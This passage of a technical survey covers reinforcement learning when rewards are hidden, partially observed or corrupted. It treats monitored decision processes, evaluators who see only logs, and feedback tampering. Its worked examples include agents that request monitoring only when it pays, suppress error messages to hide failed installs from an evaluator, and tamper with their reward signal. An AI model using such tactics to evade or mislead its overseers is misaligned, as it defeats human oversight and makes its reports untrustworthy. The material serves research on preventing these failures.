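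Chaudhari and colleagues got near-optimal results by adding one state at a time, each time choosing the state that improved the policy most. This requires measuring each trial policy's true expected return, and a designer can't do that if they can't observe a harm.

In *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026) remove the need for the evaluator. They keep the labels and use them to train a reward model that fills in the missing rewards. They deliberately set these estimates low, and lower still where the model's predictions are more uncertain.

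When rewards and state changes follow a linear model, they bound how far the trained policy can fall short of the best one. One part of the bound depends only on the fixed dataset. The other depends on how uncertain the reward model is in the states that the best policy visits, and new labels can reduce only this part. Nobody knows those states in advance, so the method labels steps that have uncertain rewards and tend to lead to states that currently look valuable.

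On a simulated maze, the method reached 95 per cent of the return achieved with full labelling after labelling 0.15 per cent of the states, compared with 2.88 per cent for random labelling. On a simulated running robot, the figures were 0.71 and 7.06 per cent. Zhang and colleagues took these labels from the simulator's reward function. Labels from human inspectors would help only if the inspectors could see the harm.

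## Agents whose actions decide whether rewards are seen

An agent that moves around can affect whether anyone observes its later actions. A household robot may enter a room with a sensor, wait until its owner comes home, or work where nobody is watching. A *monitored Markov decision process* extends partial monitoring from single choices to sequences of actions like these.

### The environment and the monitor

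*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) separates the environment, an ordinary Markov decision process, from the *monitor*, a second process that determines which of the environment's rewards the agent sees. The monitor has its own states, such as "sensor on" and "sensor off", and may have its own actions, such as asking the owner for feedback. At each step, the agent observes both states and chooses a joint action, with one part for the environment and one for the monitor. Events in the environment, such as the robot pressing a switch, can change the monitor's state.

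The environment generates a reward rᴱ. The agent receives either a number or the symbol ⊥, which means that it did not observe the reward. The monitor can also give a reward of its own, rᴹ, which is often a cost for using it and which the agent always sees. The agent's goal is to maximise the expected value of

(r₁ᴱ + r₁ᴹ) + γ(r₂ᴱ + r₂ᴹ) + γ²(r₃ᴱ + r₃ᴹ) + …

This sum includes every environment reward, whether or not the agent saw it. If the robot spills water while its owner is out, it gets no negative feedback at the time, and none later if the floor dries before the owner returns. The spill still lowers the sum. Because the reward for spilling water depends only on the environment, the robot can learn from feedback when the owner is home that spilling is bad, and use that knowledge when the owner is away.

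### Avoiding the monitor when a penalty is due

Most reinforcement learning algorithms need a number for every reward, so a developer has to decide what to do with ⊥. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues show what can go wrong in a problem with three places, A, B and C. The agent can ask for monitoring on any move without a penalty. One of the two moves between A and B has a reward of −10, and the other has a reward of 2. One of the two moves between B and C has a reward of −1, and the other has a reward of 1.

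If the learner counts ⊥ as zero, the agent records most by asking for monitoring only on the moves that pay:

| Round trip | True return | Recorded return |
|---|---|---|
| Between A and B | −8 | 2 |
| Between B and C | 0 | 1 |

The agent therefore goes back and forth between A and B. After 100 round trips it has a recorded reward of 200 but has actually lost 800, which is reward hacking. Making the penalty larger doesn't help, because the agent's choices keep the penalty from being recorded.

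The same thing happened with agents trained in a grid of nine cells, where the reward was 1 at the goal, −10 in penalty cells and −0.2 for each monitored step. When ⊥ was counted as zero, the agents crossed penalty cells unmonitored and asked for monitoring just before reaching the goal.

Discarding the steps with missing rewards caused a different failure. The agent learned only from monitored steps, so it asked for monitoring at every step and incurred a penalty each time. In a version where a button switched monitoring on and off, the agent moved at random whenever monitoring was off because it had learned nothing in that state.

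They also tried keeping two tables of values, one for environment rewards and one for monitoring costs, and choosing the action with the highest total. This worked until they added the button. In one corner of the grid, a safe route had the highest value in the first table, while crossing the penalty cells had the highest value in the second because it would stop the monitoring costs sooner. Walking into the wall had the highest total, so the agent did that.

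An agent with a *reward model* solved all three versions of the task. For each environment state and action, the model stores the average reward the agent has observed, and the agent uses this average whenever it receives ⊥. The average doesn't depend on the monitor's state, so a penalty seen with monitoring on also lowers the estimate used when monitoring is off. But the model is only useful if the agent takes the actions needed to observe the rewards.

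### Why optimism fails in a corridor with two coins

In *Beyond Optimism*, Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling use a corridor to show why optimistic algorithms, which favour anything they have seen little of, can fail when rewards are hidden. A small coin lies at the left end and a large coin at the right, and the agent starts next to the small one. It sees a coin's value only if it has first pressed a button, and pressing the button gives it a negative reward.

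Suppose the corridor has six cells, the coins are worth 0.1 and 1, and γ is 0.9. The button is in the starting cell, and pressing it gives a reward of −0.2. An episode ends when the agent takes a coin. The left coin is one move away and the right coin is four. At first, the agent assumes each coin is worth 1.

| Plan | Optimistic value | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Left coin, no button | 0.90 | 0.09 |
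| Right coin, no button | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Button, then left coin | 0.70 | −0.11 |
| Button, then right coin | 0.46 | 0.46 |

If rewards were always visible, the agent would take the left coin, see 0.1 and lower its estimate. In the next episode it would try the right coin, find that it was worth 1 and keep taking it.

With hidden rewards, the agent takes the left coin and receives ⊥, so the optimistic values in its table stay the same and it makes the same choice in the next episode. It can repeat this forever, earning 0.09 per episode when it could earn 0.66. Pressing the button once on the way to the left coin would reveal that coin's reward of 0.1 and make the right coin look better. The press reduces the agent's reward by 0.2, about a third of what it loses in every episode by taking the left coin.

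The agent never presses the button because, for any given pair of coin values, pressing it only subtracts 0.2. Thompson sampling fails for the same reason. It draws one plausible set of rewards at random and does what would be best if they were true. Some draws may send the agent to the right, but none makes the button worth pressing. Pressing it could help the agent act better afterwards, but neither method takes that benefit into account.

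### Paying to see a reward

*Active reinforcement learning* is the simpler case in which the agent can see the reward of any action by accepting a fixed penalty, called the query cost. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) gives the example of a trial of two cheap treatments in which having doctors evaluate each additional patient costs £5,000. If the treatments still look almost equally good after 200 patients, the researchers must decide whether another evaluation is worth the money.

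*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) analysed the bandit version of this problem. The bandit version belongs to the "hard" class of partial monitoring games, because each query reduces the agent's total reward by the same amount however close two actions are in value.

They also show that in a bandit the agent should make all its queries at the start. If it skips a query, it enters the next round with the same knowledge and less time to use new information, so a query that wasn't worth making before still isn't.

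Deciding when to stop querying is hard because one more observation seldom changes which action looks best, so an agent that values each query separately stops too soon. Krueger and colleagues propose a rule that estimates how many queries in a row it would take for the second-best action to look as good as the best. The rule then compares the total cost of those queries with the loss the agent can expect if it commits to its current choice. For example, if eight queries at a cost of 2 each could change which action looks best, the agent continues only if the expected loss from committing now is more than 16, or some tuned multiple of that. In simulations, the rule never quite beat the best alternative at a given query cost, but it was more reliable across different costs.

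When actions lead to new states, the agent also has to decide where to query. Schulze and Evans describe a chain of states in which the agent chooses at only one point. If the choice comes at the end, the agent should query only there, because it will collect all the earlier rewards whatever it does. If the choice comes at the beginning, every later reward helps determine which branch is better, so all of them may be worth querying.

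Their algorithm, BAMCP++, simulates possible futures, including what the agent might learn from a query. An existing algorithm of this kind queried far too little because its simulated agents did not use what they had learned from a query, which made queries look worthless. Without queries, the real agent learned nothing that could improve the simulations. BAMCP++ lets the simulated agents learn during a simulation. It was close to optimal on small problems. In theory, as the number of simulations grows, its choices approach the best possible given the agent's initial beliefs.

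Active reinforcement learning assumes that the agent can see any reward immediately by accepting a penalty. When a monitor controls whether the agent sees rewards, the agent may have to do more, such as walk to a button or take a particular sequence of actions.

### Directed exploration

Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling solve the corridor problem by making exploration independent of the estimated rewards. Their agent counts how often it has taken each joint action in each joint state. At step t, it finds the state-action pair with the lowest count, N. If log(t)/N is above a threshold, the agent moves toward that state to take that action. Otherwise, it takes the action that currently looks best.

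In the corridor, taking the left coin with monitoring on is one such combination. Its count stays at zero until the agent has pressed the button and gone left, so the agent eventually does this even though other plans look better. It then does the same with the right coin, and the reward model learns both values.

Exploration becomes rarer over time because the logarithm grows slowly. With the threshold of 0.01 used in the experiments, the agent must have tried every combination about 920 times by step 10,000 to stop exploring, and about 1,380 times by step 1,000,000. The required number of tries grows by only half when the run is a hundred times longer.

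To learn how to reach each combination, the agent trains a separate value function with an artificial reward of 1 for reaching that combination and 0 for everything else. The agent can always observe this reward, whatever state the monitor is in. However, the agent has to store many values. A grid of 36 cells with five actions and a monitor that is on or off has 360 combinations, so the agent needs 360 tables with 360 entries each.

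They prove that the share of time spent exploring falls towards zero and that the agent's behaviour converges to an optimal policy. The proof is for finitely many states and actions, and requires that:

- the agent can get from any joint state and action to any other;
- for every environment reward, there is some situation in which the agent can observe it;
- the monitor is *truthful*, meaning that it shows either the true reward or ⊥.

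They compared the method with five others, including optimism and several kinds of exploration bonus, on small grids with five kinds of monitor. It was the only one that found the optimal policy in the vast majority of runs for every grid and monitor. The other methods learned worse policies even when the monitor just hid half of all non-zero rewards at random. However, the scores measure the best policy the agent had learned, not the reward it collected during training. The agent was still exploring when training ended, so the results would look less favourable to a designer who cares about losses during training.

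### Rewards that no one can ever observe

If some reward is never observable, no algorithm can be sure of finding the best policy. A more modest goal is the *minimax-optimal policy*, which does best if every reward that can never be observed takes its worst possible value.

Kazemipour and colleagues illustrate this in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* with an agent that can go right to a snake, up to some gold bars, or left to either another snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold. The agent can never see what is on the left, so the minimax-optimal policy is to take the gold, even if the chest is there.

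In one experiment, a snake is worth −10, gold 0.1 and a chest 1. Compared with going left, an agent that takes the gold gives up 0.9 if the left path leads to the chest and gains 10.1 if it leads to the snake. An agent maximising average reward would go left only if the chance of a chest was above about 92 per cent.

Monitored MBIE-EB builds on an earlier optimistic algorithm, model-based interval estimation with exploration bonus (MBIE-EB). MBIE-EB estimates rewards and transitions from experience, adds a bonus for state-action pairs it has rarely tried, and computes the best policy for the resulting model.

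The new algorithm gives each unknown quantity its own bonus. It values a joint action at

(estimated rᴱ + βᴱ/√nᴱ) + (estimated rᴹ + βᴹ/√nᴹ) + β/√n,

plus the value of the states it leads to. Here nᴱ is the number of times the agent has seen the reward for this environment state and action. The count nᴹ is the number of times it has taken this monitor action in this monitor state, and n is the number of times it has tried the whole combination. The constants β, βᴱ and βᴹ set the sizes of the bonuses. The last bonus covers uncertainty about which state comes next. Separate counts save effort, since an agent that has learned what monitoring costs in one room doesn't have to learn it again in the next.

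If a reward is never observable, nᴱ stays at zero and the bonus never shrinks, so the agent would keep going back forever. The algorithm therefore replaces the first bracket with the worst possible environment reward while nᴱ is zero. In the example, this steers the agent away from the left path.

This pessimism creates another problem, because the agent would also avoid rewards that it could observe with some persistence. So the algorithm sets aside some episodes for observation. In these episodes it ignores the ordinary rewards and gives the agent an artificial reward for trying actions whose true reward it has never seen. The size of this reward is an upper estimate of the chance that the next try will succeed. After n failed tries it is

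1 − e^(−b/n),

where b is a constant that sets how cautious the estimate is. With b = 5, the estimate is 0.39 after 10 failures, 0.05 after 100 and 0.005 after 1,000. The agent gradually gives up on rewards that never appear, and the other episodes follow the pessimistic values. In the experiments, the number of observation episodes grew only with the logarithm of the total, so they took up a shrinking share of training.

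### How long the algorithm takes

The theorem for Monitored MBIE-EB says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's policy is within ε of the minimax-optimal value at all but about

S · A · H / (ε³(1 − γ)⁵ρ)

time steps, leaving out constants and logarithms. S and A are the numbers of joint states and joint actions, H is the maximum length of an episode, and ρ is the smallest non-zero probability of observing a reward. Real rewards can't be lower than the worst case, so a policy's true value is at least its worst-case value.

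If the agent sees the reward in only one try out of 20, the bound is 20 times as large as when it sees every reward. Kazemipour and colleagues prove for bandits that this dependence on ρ is essentially unavoidable. The other factors are a bigger problem in practice. With 100 states, five actions, episodes of 50 steps, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and ρ = 1, the expression comes to 2.5 trillion steps. The theorem shows that the agent makes a limited number of mistakes, but Kazemipour and colleagues had to tune the constants by hand in their experiments.

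On small problems the algorithm learned far faster than the bound suggests. Across 48 combinations of grid and monitor, it did better than directed exploration, the best earlier method, on 43 and about equally well on the other five.

Another test, Bottleneck, had cells with a reward of −10 that the agent could never observe. Monitored MBIE-EB learned to avoid them and reach the treasure chest. Directed exploration kept visiting them, because its reward model started with random guesses for those cells and never received data to correct them. When the button-operated monitor showed rewards only 5 per cent of the time, Monitored MBIE-EB still found the minimax-optimal policy, but more slowly. Giving it a description of the monitor in advance cut the steps it needed by 30 per cent on average.

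Two details make the Bottleneck comparison less one-sided. Directed exploration also reaches the right policy eventually if its initial values are pessimistic, so its failure comes from those values and not from how it explores. The hidden cells also had the worst possible reward, so pessimism was bound to do well, and the test doesn't measure how much reward pessimism loses when hidden rewards are good.

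### What the guarantees require

The guarantees don't cover the original shortcut example, because its monitor isn't truthful. The agent sees a number for the payoff that leaves out the harm. Seeing that number makes nᴱ nonzero, so the pessimism doesn't apply. The method would help only if the record showed ⊥ whenever the harm was unknown.

Even with a truthful monitor, the reward model learns too high an average if rewards are random and the monitor tends to hide the bad ones. The same thing happened to the learner that dropped uninspected tries when people hid the damage. The problem doesn't arise when a given action in a given state always has the same reward.

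The designer also has to decide what belongs to the monitor and what to the environment. A designer who treats the owner's presence as part of the monitor assumes that a spill is equally bad whether or not the owner is home. If the owner always wipes up spills before anyone slips, the agent will see small penalties and wrongly apply them to spills nobody cleans up.

The designer must also give Monitored MBIE-EB the worst possible reward. Suppose one route crosses an unobservable cell and leads to a reward of 1, and another is fully visible and leads to 0.1. If the designer sets the worst reward at −0.5, the first route appears to return at least 0.5 (ignoring discounting), so the agent takes it. But if the cell's true reward is −10, each trip returns −9. Setting the worst reward much lower protects against this mistake but makes the agent avoid unobservable cells even when the alternative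 is very poor.

Even with the right limit, the agent avoids good actions whose value it can't see. If a hospital never recorded a treatment's results, for example, the agent would avoid that treatment even if it was the best one available.

Finally, the algorithm counts visits to every state. This is feasible for a small grid but not for states such as camera images, because the agent may never see the same image twice.

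### Guessing unseen rewards from similar situations

Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, replaced the tables with neural networks. They trained one network to predict rewards from the monitored steps and another to choose actions using those predictions. They tested this on a simulated robot that waters plants in a room of 100 cells, a task with more than 10²¹ states, far too many for a table. The robot gets a reward of 1 for watering a dry plant, −1 for watering a wet one and −0.2 for watering the floor.

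In one experiment, the robot could see rewards only in the left half of the room. Under the earlier definition, no algorithm could guarantee an optimal policy, because plants on the right might need different treatment. The robot nevertheless learned to water the plants in both halves about equally well. The network generalized from the plants on the left to those on the right because they looked alike, and in this case they did need the same treatment. Monitored MBIE-EB would have assigned the lowest possible reward to watering on the right and left those plants dry.

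They then added cacti to the right half only. Watering a cactus had a reward of −1, which the robot never saw. It watered the cacti about as often as the plants, although the two looked different in its input. The network's average squared error was over two billion times larger for unmonitored rewards than for monitored ones, mainly because the error on monitored rewards was almost zero. Checking the predictions against the available data would therefore have revealed no problem.

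To make the robot more cautious, they trained 500 reward networks from different random starting points. Networks trained on the same data tend to give similar scores to familiar plants and different scores to unfamiliar ones. To train one cautious policy, they repeatedly drew ten networks at random and improved the policy's behaviour according to the network that gave it the lowest score.

In this last experiment, the robot could see rewards for both plants and cacti in the left half, and the right half also contained new kinds of plant. With a single reward network, the robot watered one new kind about four times per episode, more often than it watered the ordinary plants on the left. This number varied widely between runs. The cautious policy watered the new kind about 80 per cent less often and ordinary plants 16 to 29 per cent more often.

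This kind of caution works only when the networks disagree, and it has no guarantee like the one for Monitored MBIE-EB. If all 500 networks made the same wrong prediction about a cactus, even the lowest score would favour watering it. The test was also easier than the one the robot had failed, because this time the robot had seen what happens when it waters a cactus.

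## Evaluators who see only part of what happened

An agent in a monitored decision process can tell when a reward is missing. But when a person scores the agent, it always receives a reward, even if the person saw only some of the events. For example, a ChatGPT user can rate an answer without seeing the web pages the model read to write it. The rater has to guess at what they didn't see, and training then rewards whatever leads to a favourable guess.

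*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what RLHF teaches a model when the evaluator sees only part of what happened. The events this evaluator misses have already taken place. Liang and colleagues point out that foresight ratings instead go wrong because the rater mispredicts what will happen later.

### What training maximises

Let s be the full sequence of states in an episode and G(s) its true return. The agent sees every state, but the evaluator sees only an observation O(s), such as a log file. Several sequences can produce the same observation. The evaluator's belief B(s′ | o) is the probability they give to the sequence s′ after seeing o, and they value the episode at its expected return under that belief:

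G_obs(s) = sum over all s′ of B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′).

The evaluator usually compares two episodes. Lang and colleagues assume that they prefer the first with probability

1/(1 + exp(−β(G_obs(s₁) − G_obs(s₂)))),

where β measures how consistently they pick the episode that looks better. With β = 1, an episode that looks better by 2 wins 88 per cent of the time.

Standard RLHF treats these choices as if the evaluator had seen everything. With enough comparisons, it learns G_obs up to a constant and trains the policy π to maximize the average G_obs, written J_obs(π). This average is the recorded return in this setting, and J(π) is the average true return. Lang and colleagues show that DPO has the same problem.

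Real evaluators would make mistakes that the model leaves out, because it assumes that they know what they want and can average over all the possibilities.

### A failed installation that leaves no trace

In the main example, an agent installs a graphics driver on a user's computer and can then try to install CUDA, a package for computing on graphics cards. The evaluator sees only the log, which normally shows whether the attempt succeeded or failed. But the agent can add a command that suppresses error messages, so that a success still appears in the log but a failure leaves no entry.

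Installing the driver is worth 1 point and installing CUDA is worth 10. A failed attempt to install CUDA loses 5 points, or 6 if the agent hides the failure. Suppose half of all attempts succeed. When CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the evaluator thinks it equally likely that the agent hid a failure or never tried to install it.

A normal attempt returns 11 if it succeeds and −4 if it fails, which averages 3.5. The evaluator can see which of these happened, so the observed return is also 3.5. With errors suppressed, the true returns are 11 and −5, which average 3. But when the log mentions only the driver, the evaluator assigns it −2, halfway between 1 for stopping and −5 for a hidden failure. The observed return is therefore (11 − 2)/2 = 4.5.

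| Policy | True return | Observed return |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Attempt with errors suppressed | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stop after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 |

Training selects the policy that suppresses errors. Compared with normal logging, suppressing errors raises the observed return by 1 but lowers the true return by 0.5, which is reward hacking.

A more suspicious evaluator would prevent this. Suppressing errors benefits the agent only if the evaluator rates a silent log above a logged failure, which happens here only if the evaluator thinks the chance of a hidden failure is below 5/6.

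An evaluator's suspicion of hidden failures causes a different problem when CUDA is unlikely to install. If attempts succeed one time in ten, the best policy is to stop after installing the driver, for a true return of 1. But if the evaluator believes a silent log has a 90 per cent chance of hiding a failure, they value it at −4.4. A normal attempt, which leaves any failure visible, averages −2.5. Training therefore favours attempting the CUDA installation over stopping, even though the attempt will probably fail.

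Making the evaluator less suspicious doesn't lead training to favor stopping either. Stopping always leaves a silent log. Attempting the task with errors suppressed leaves the same log if the attempt fails and a much better one if it succeeds, so the evaluator rates it above stopping on average, however suspicious the evaluator is.

The error would disappear if the evaluator knew the agent's policy. An evaluator who knew that the agent always attempts CUDA and suppresses errors would read a silent log as a failure and value the policy correctly at 3. Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs equals J for an evaluator who knows the policy and the environment exactly and reasons perfectly about them. In their main model, however, the evaluator's beliefs stay the same while training changes the policy.

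### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define two errors for each episode:

overestimation error E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

underestimation error E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)).

They average each error over a policy's episodes and compare the policy with a reference, here the best policy for the true return.

- A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher average overestimation error than the reference and a higher observed return.
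- A policy shows *overjustification* if it has a lower average underestimation error than the reference and a lower true return.

Neither definition requires an intention to deceive. Suppressing errors in the CUDA example is deceptive inflation. Half the time it produces an episode worth −5 that looks worth −2, so its average overestimation error is 1.5, compared with 0 for normal logging.

An agent that overjustifies gives up real value to avoid looking worse than it is. Lang and colleagues compare such an agent to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

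In their second example, an agent has installed Python and can add NumPy, a library for numerical work. The default log mentions only failures. A verbose option also reports success, but with a long output that the user dislikes. Installing NumPy is worth 5, while a failed attempt and the verbose output after a success are each worth −1. Attempts succeed half the time. When the log doesn't mention NumPy, a trusting evaluator puts the probability that the agent installed it at 90 per cent, and a sceptical one puts it at 10 per cent. The table leaves out the value of Python, which is the same for every policy.

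| Policy | True return | Observed return, trusting evaluator | Observed return, sceptical evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install with default logging | 2.0 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Install with verbose logging | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Do not install | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

The sceptical evaluator trains the agent to use verbose logging, which is overjustification. The trusting evaluator trains it to skip NumPy altogether.

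The central theorem applies when the state alone determines the observation. Suppose the policy π maximises J_obs but not J, and π* maximises J but not J_obs. Then π must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π*.

The proof starts from the fact that E⁺ − E⁻ = G_obs − G in every episode. Averaging over a policy's episodes gives Ē⁺ − Ē⁻ = J_obs − J. Because π looks better than π* but is worse,

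[J_obs(π) − J_obs(π*)] + [J(π*) − J(π)] > 0.

Substituting the averages and regrouping gives

[Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁺(π*)] + [Ē⁻(π*) − Ē⁻(π)] > 0.

At least one bracket must be positive. A positive first bracket means deceptive inflation, and a positive second bracket means overjustification. In the first CUDA example, the upper line is 1 + 0.5 and the lower line is 1.5 + 0.

The theorem classifies failures but doesn't predict how often they happen or how bad they are. Its labels can also be odd. With the trusting evaluator, the agent that skips NumPy counts as overjustifying as well as deceiving, because installing NumPy with default logging has a small underestimation error and skipping it has no underestimation error. An overestimated policy isn't necessarily bad. In an example from Lang and colleagues, the best available action looks better than it is.

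### Correcting for a known belief

A designer who knows the evaluator's belief can treat each rating as a judgement of what the evaluator thinks happened. The feedback then determines the true return up to a constant and a remainder that Lang and colleagues call the *ambiguity*. Let Γ be the matrix that turns the rewards of states into the returns of sequences, and B the matrix that turns those returns into the evaluator's expected returns. The ambiguity is

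ker B ∩ im Γ.

It contains every change to the return that some reward function could produce (im Γ) and that averages to zero under the evaluator's belief for every observation (ker B). Such a change doesn't affect any choice probability, so more comparisons can't reveal it.

The CUDA example has this problem. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the evaluator thinks the two cases are equally likely, they give the same feedback whether they value both at 10 or value success with errors suppressed at 30 and success without suppression at −10. A learner that inferred the second pair of values would train the agent to suppress errors, even though it had modelled the evaluator's belief perfectly.

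The NumPy example has no ambiguity. Skipping NumPy and installing it with default logging leave the same silent log, but the learner can work out the value of skipping it from other logs. For example, it can work out what Python is worth by comparing failed NumPy installations with and without Python. The sceptical evaluator rates the silent log 0.5 higher than Python alone and sees a 10 per cent chance that NumPy was installed, so NumPy must be worth 0.5/0.1 = 5.

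This is the same as dividing a recorded harm by its chance of being recorded, and it is similarly sensitive to errors when the probability is small. If the designer assumes 12 per cent instead of 10, the estimate falls to 4.2. For the trusting evaluator, assuming 92 per cent instead of 90 gives 4.9. Lang and colleagues prove that, in cases without ambiguity, a small error in the assumed belief changes the inferred return by at most a fixed multiple of that error. The multiple can be large when very different returns would produce nearly the same feedback.

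Timing can also remove ambiguity. In another of their examples, two states look identical to the evaluator, but the agent tends to stay out of sight for longer after entering one of them. The learner can use the time out of sight to work out the value of each state.

They tested the correction on the CUDA and NumPy examples with a simulated evaluator, fitting a reward model to the choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of possible episodes. Ordinary RLHF led to a suboptimal policy in all four settings. Modelling the evaluator's belief led to the best policy in three. In the fourth, the agent still suppressed errors because of the remaining ambiguity. Ambiguity also remained in one of the three successful settings, and they attributed that success to luck.

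They also varied the evaluator's belief and the penalties for hidden errors and verbose logs. Ordinary RLHF changed policy where the formulas predicted, except in four cases in the NumPy example. These experiments test the mathematics in tiny environments with an evaluator who behaves exactly as the theory assumes. The experiments don't show how a designer could find out what a real person believes.

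*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) makes the belief model more realistic by using beliefs about features, since people don't assign probabilities to whole sequences of states. In an early experiment, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand and sometimes thought it was grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. They gave positive feedback, and ordinary training credited putting the hand in front of the ball. A learner given the evaluators' beliefs could have credited grasping instead.

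In this model, the true return is the sum of the features' values, each weighted by how strongly the feature is present. The evaluator uses the same values but weights them by how strongly they believe each feature to be present. The ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs vary enough between observations. For example, the features might be grasping the ball and scratching the table. If every video that suggests a grasp also suggests a scratch to the same degree, the learner can find only their combined value.

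Lang and Forré also show that the designer doesn't need the exact belief model. A more flexible model is enough if it can represent every return and feedback that the true one allows and still leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building such a model from the internal features of large AI models, but their paper is theoretical and they don't test the idea.

### A monitor that reads the whole record

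A designer can have another model read the full record instead of correcting for what the evaluator misses. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a monitor alongside the agent. The monitor reads everything the agent did, including its tool use, and either describes a deception or reports that there was none. A fixed verifier gives the monitor c points for correctly exposing a deception, 0 for correctly reporting none and −c for anything else. The agent's reward is the evaluator's score minus λ times the monitor's points.

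They prove that with a perfect verifier and a large enough penalty, the agent is honest at every equilibrium. At an equilibrium, the monitor responds as well as possible to every record, and the agent does as well as possible against that monitor. The expected penalty for a dishonest policy must exceed the amount by which its evaluation error, J_obs − J, is larger than that of the best honest policy. In the first CUDA example, suppressing errors increases the evaluation error by 1.5 and produces a hidden failure half the time, so the condition is λc > 3. This is stricter than necessary, since the agent already prefers normal logging to suppressing errors when λc > 2.

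The monitor still does best by reporting correctly if the verifier's average score is always off by less than c/2, because a correct report deserves at least c points more than an incorrect one. The proof then requires a stricter condition on the penalty.

Li and colleagues trained language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on role-playing, online shopping and question answering with a search tool. Their method beat the strongest alternative by 26.0 per cent at reducing deception in role-playing. It also led by 15.3 per cent in question answering and 39.8 per cent in shopping, measured by the share of tasks completed without deception. The gains persisted when the monitor was notably less capable than the agent. The monitor can expose only what is in the record, so the method doesn't cover harm that appears after the record ends.

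### Rewards distorted by the agent's situation

The corrupted-reward model of Everitt and colleagues covers errors from any source, including broken sensors. Each state s has a true reward R(s) and a corruption function Cₛ, and the agent observes Cₛ(R(s)). For example, standing in the shower may short-circuit a household robot's reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reward. Everitt and colleagues argue that, without further information, the robot can't rule out that the shower's reward is real and the reward for baking a cake is false.

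Limiting the number of corrupt states doesn't solve the problem by itself. Everitt and colleagues construct problems in which at most two states are corrupt, many states have high true rewards, and the agent can reach any state and stay there. An agent that maximises the observed reward can still lose 1 − 1/n per step in the long run, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt and 1 is the highest reward, so with 100 such states it can lose 0.99. An agent that knows about the corruption and tries to maximise the true reward can lose just as much, because it settles on the state that seems best and has no evidence that this state is corrupt.

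A *quantilising* agent can limit the harm from corrupt rewards by picking at random among the states whose observed reward is above a threshold. If high rewards are common and at most 0.1 per cent of states are corrupt, most of the states it chooses from have genuine rewards, and it loses at most about 0.06 in reward per step.

The agents that do badly learn about a state's reward only while they are in that state, so nothing contradicts a false reading. With *decoupled* feedback, an agent in one state can receive a report about another. Suppose there are two states, and the agent knows that at most one of them distorts the reports it receives there. In both states, it receives reports that the first state's reward is 0 and the second's is 1. These must be the true rewards, because otherwise both states would have to be distorting the reports. With ordinary feedback, the agent would observe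 0 in the first state and 1 in the second, and the true rewards could be (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1).

In general, the agent can learn the true rewards if it observes each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states, where q is the maximum number of corrupt states. With q = 3, seven observations are enough because at least four of them are correct.

This works for a faulty sensor because the distortion depends on where the agent is when it receives the report. The CUDA evaluator's mistake comes from the silent log, so seven evaluators who all trust silent logs would all be wrong. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a supervisor's misjudgements probably need different assumptions.

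Other assumptions can make corrupted rewards usable. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) lets an adversary replace some rewards with any value, but those rewards are chosen at random, so every action still receives uncorrupted rewards. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) corrects for an automatic evaluator's error rates. Suppose an evaluator passes 80 per cent of successful attempts and 20 per cent of failed ones. A policy with success rate x then has a pass rate of 0.2 + 0.6x, so a pass rate of 65 per cent implies a success rate of 75 per cent. But an agent that always fails and has learned to hide it could pass every time, and the same calculation would then give a success rate of 133 per cent.

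### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses decoupling for agents that can interfere with their own feedback. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor how much they approve of the other, and it trains only on that answer. The agent doesn't add up later rewards, so the supervisor has to consider an action's later consequences when judging it.

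Suppose the supervisor scores working 1 and tampering 0, but carrying out the tampering adds 10 to the score the agent receives at that step. The agent chooses each action half the time. In ordinary training, working scores 1 and tampering scores 10. With decoupling, the extra 10 arrives in half the cases whichever action the agent asked about, so working averages 6 and tampering averages 5, the same difference of 1 as there would be without tampering.

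For policy-gradient training, the proof takes one line. Each update moves the policy's parameters in proportion to the score times ∇log π(k), where k is the action the agent asked about. If tampering adds c to the score, and c is independent of k, it contributes on average

E[c] · E[∇log π(k)] = E[c] · 0 = 0.

The second expectation is zero because the action probabilities always sum to 1, so the average update is the same as without tampering. Uesato and colleagues also prove that a version of Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, learns the correct differences in approval.

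The guarantee holds only if tampering adds the same amount whichever action the agent asks about. If tampering added 10 only when the agent asked about tampering, the averages would be 1 for working and 5 for tampering, and the agent would learn to tamper.

The method was tested in a 3D simulation where an agent collects apples. The agent's feedback is stored as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or carry away.

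| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

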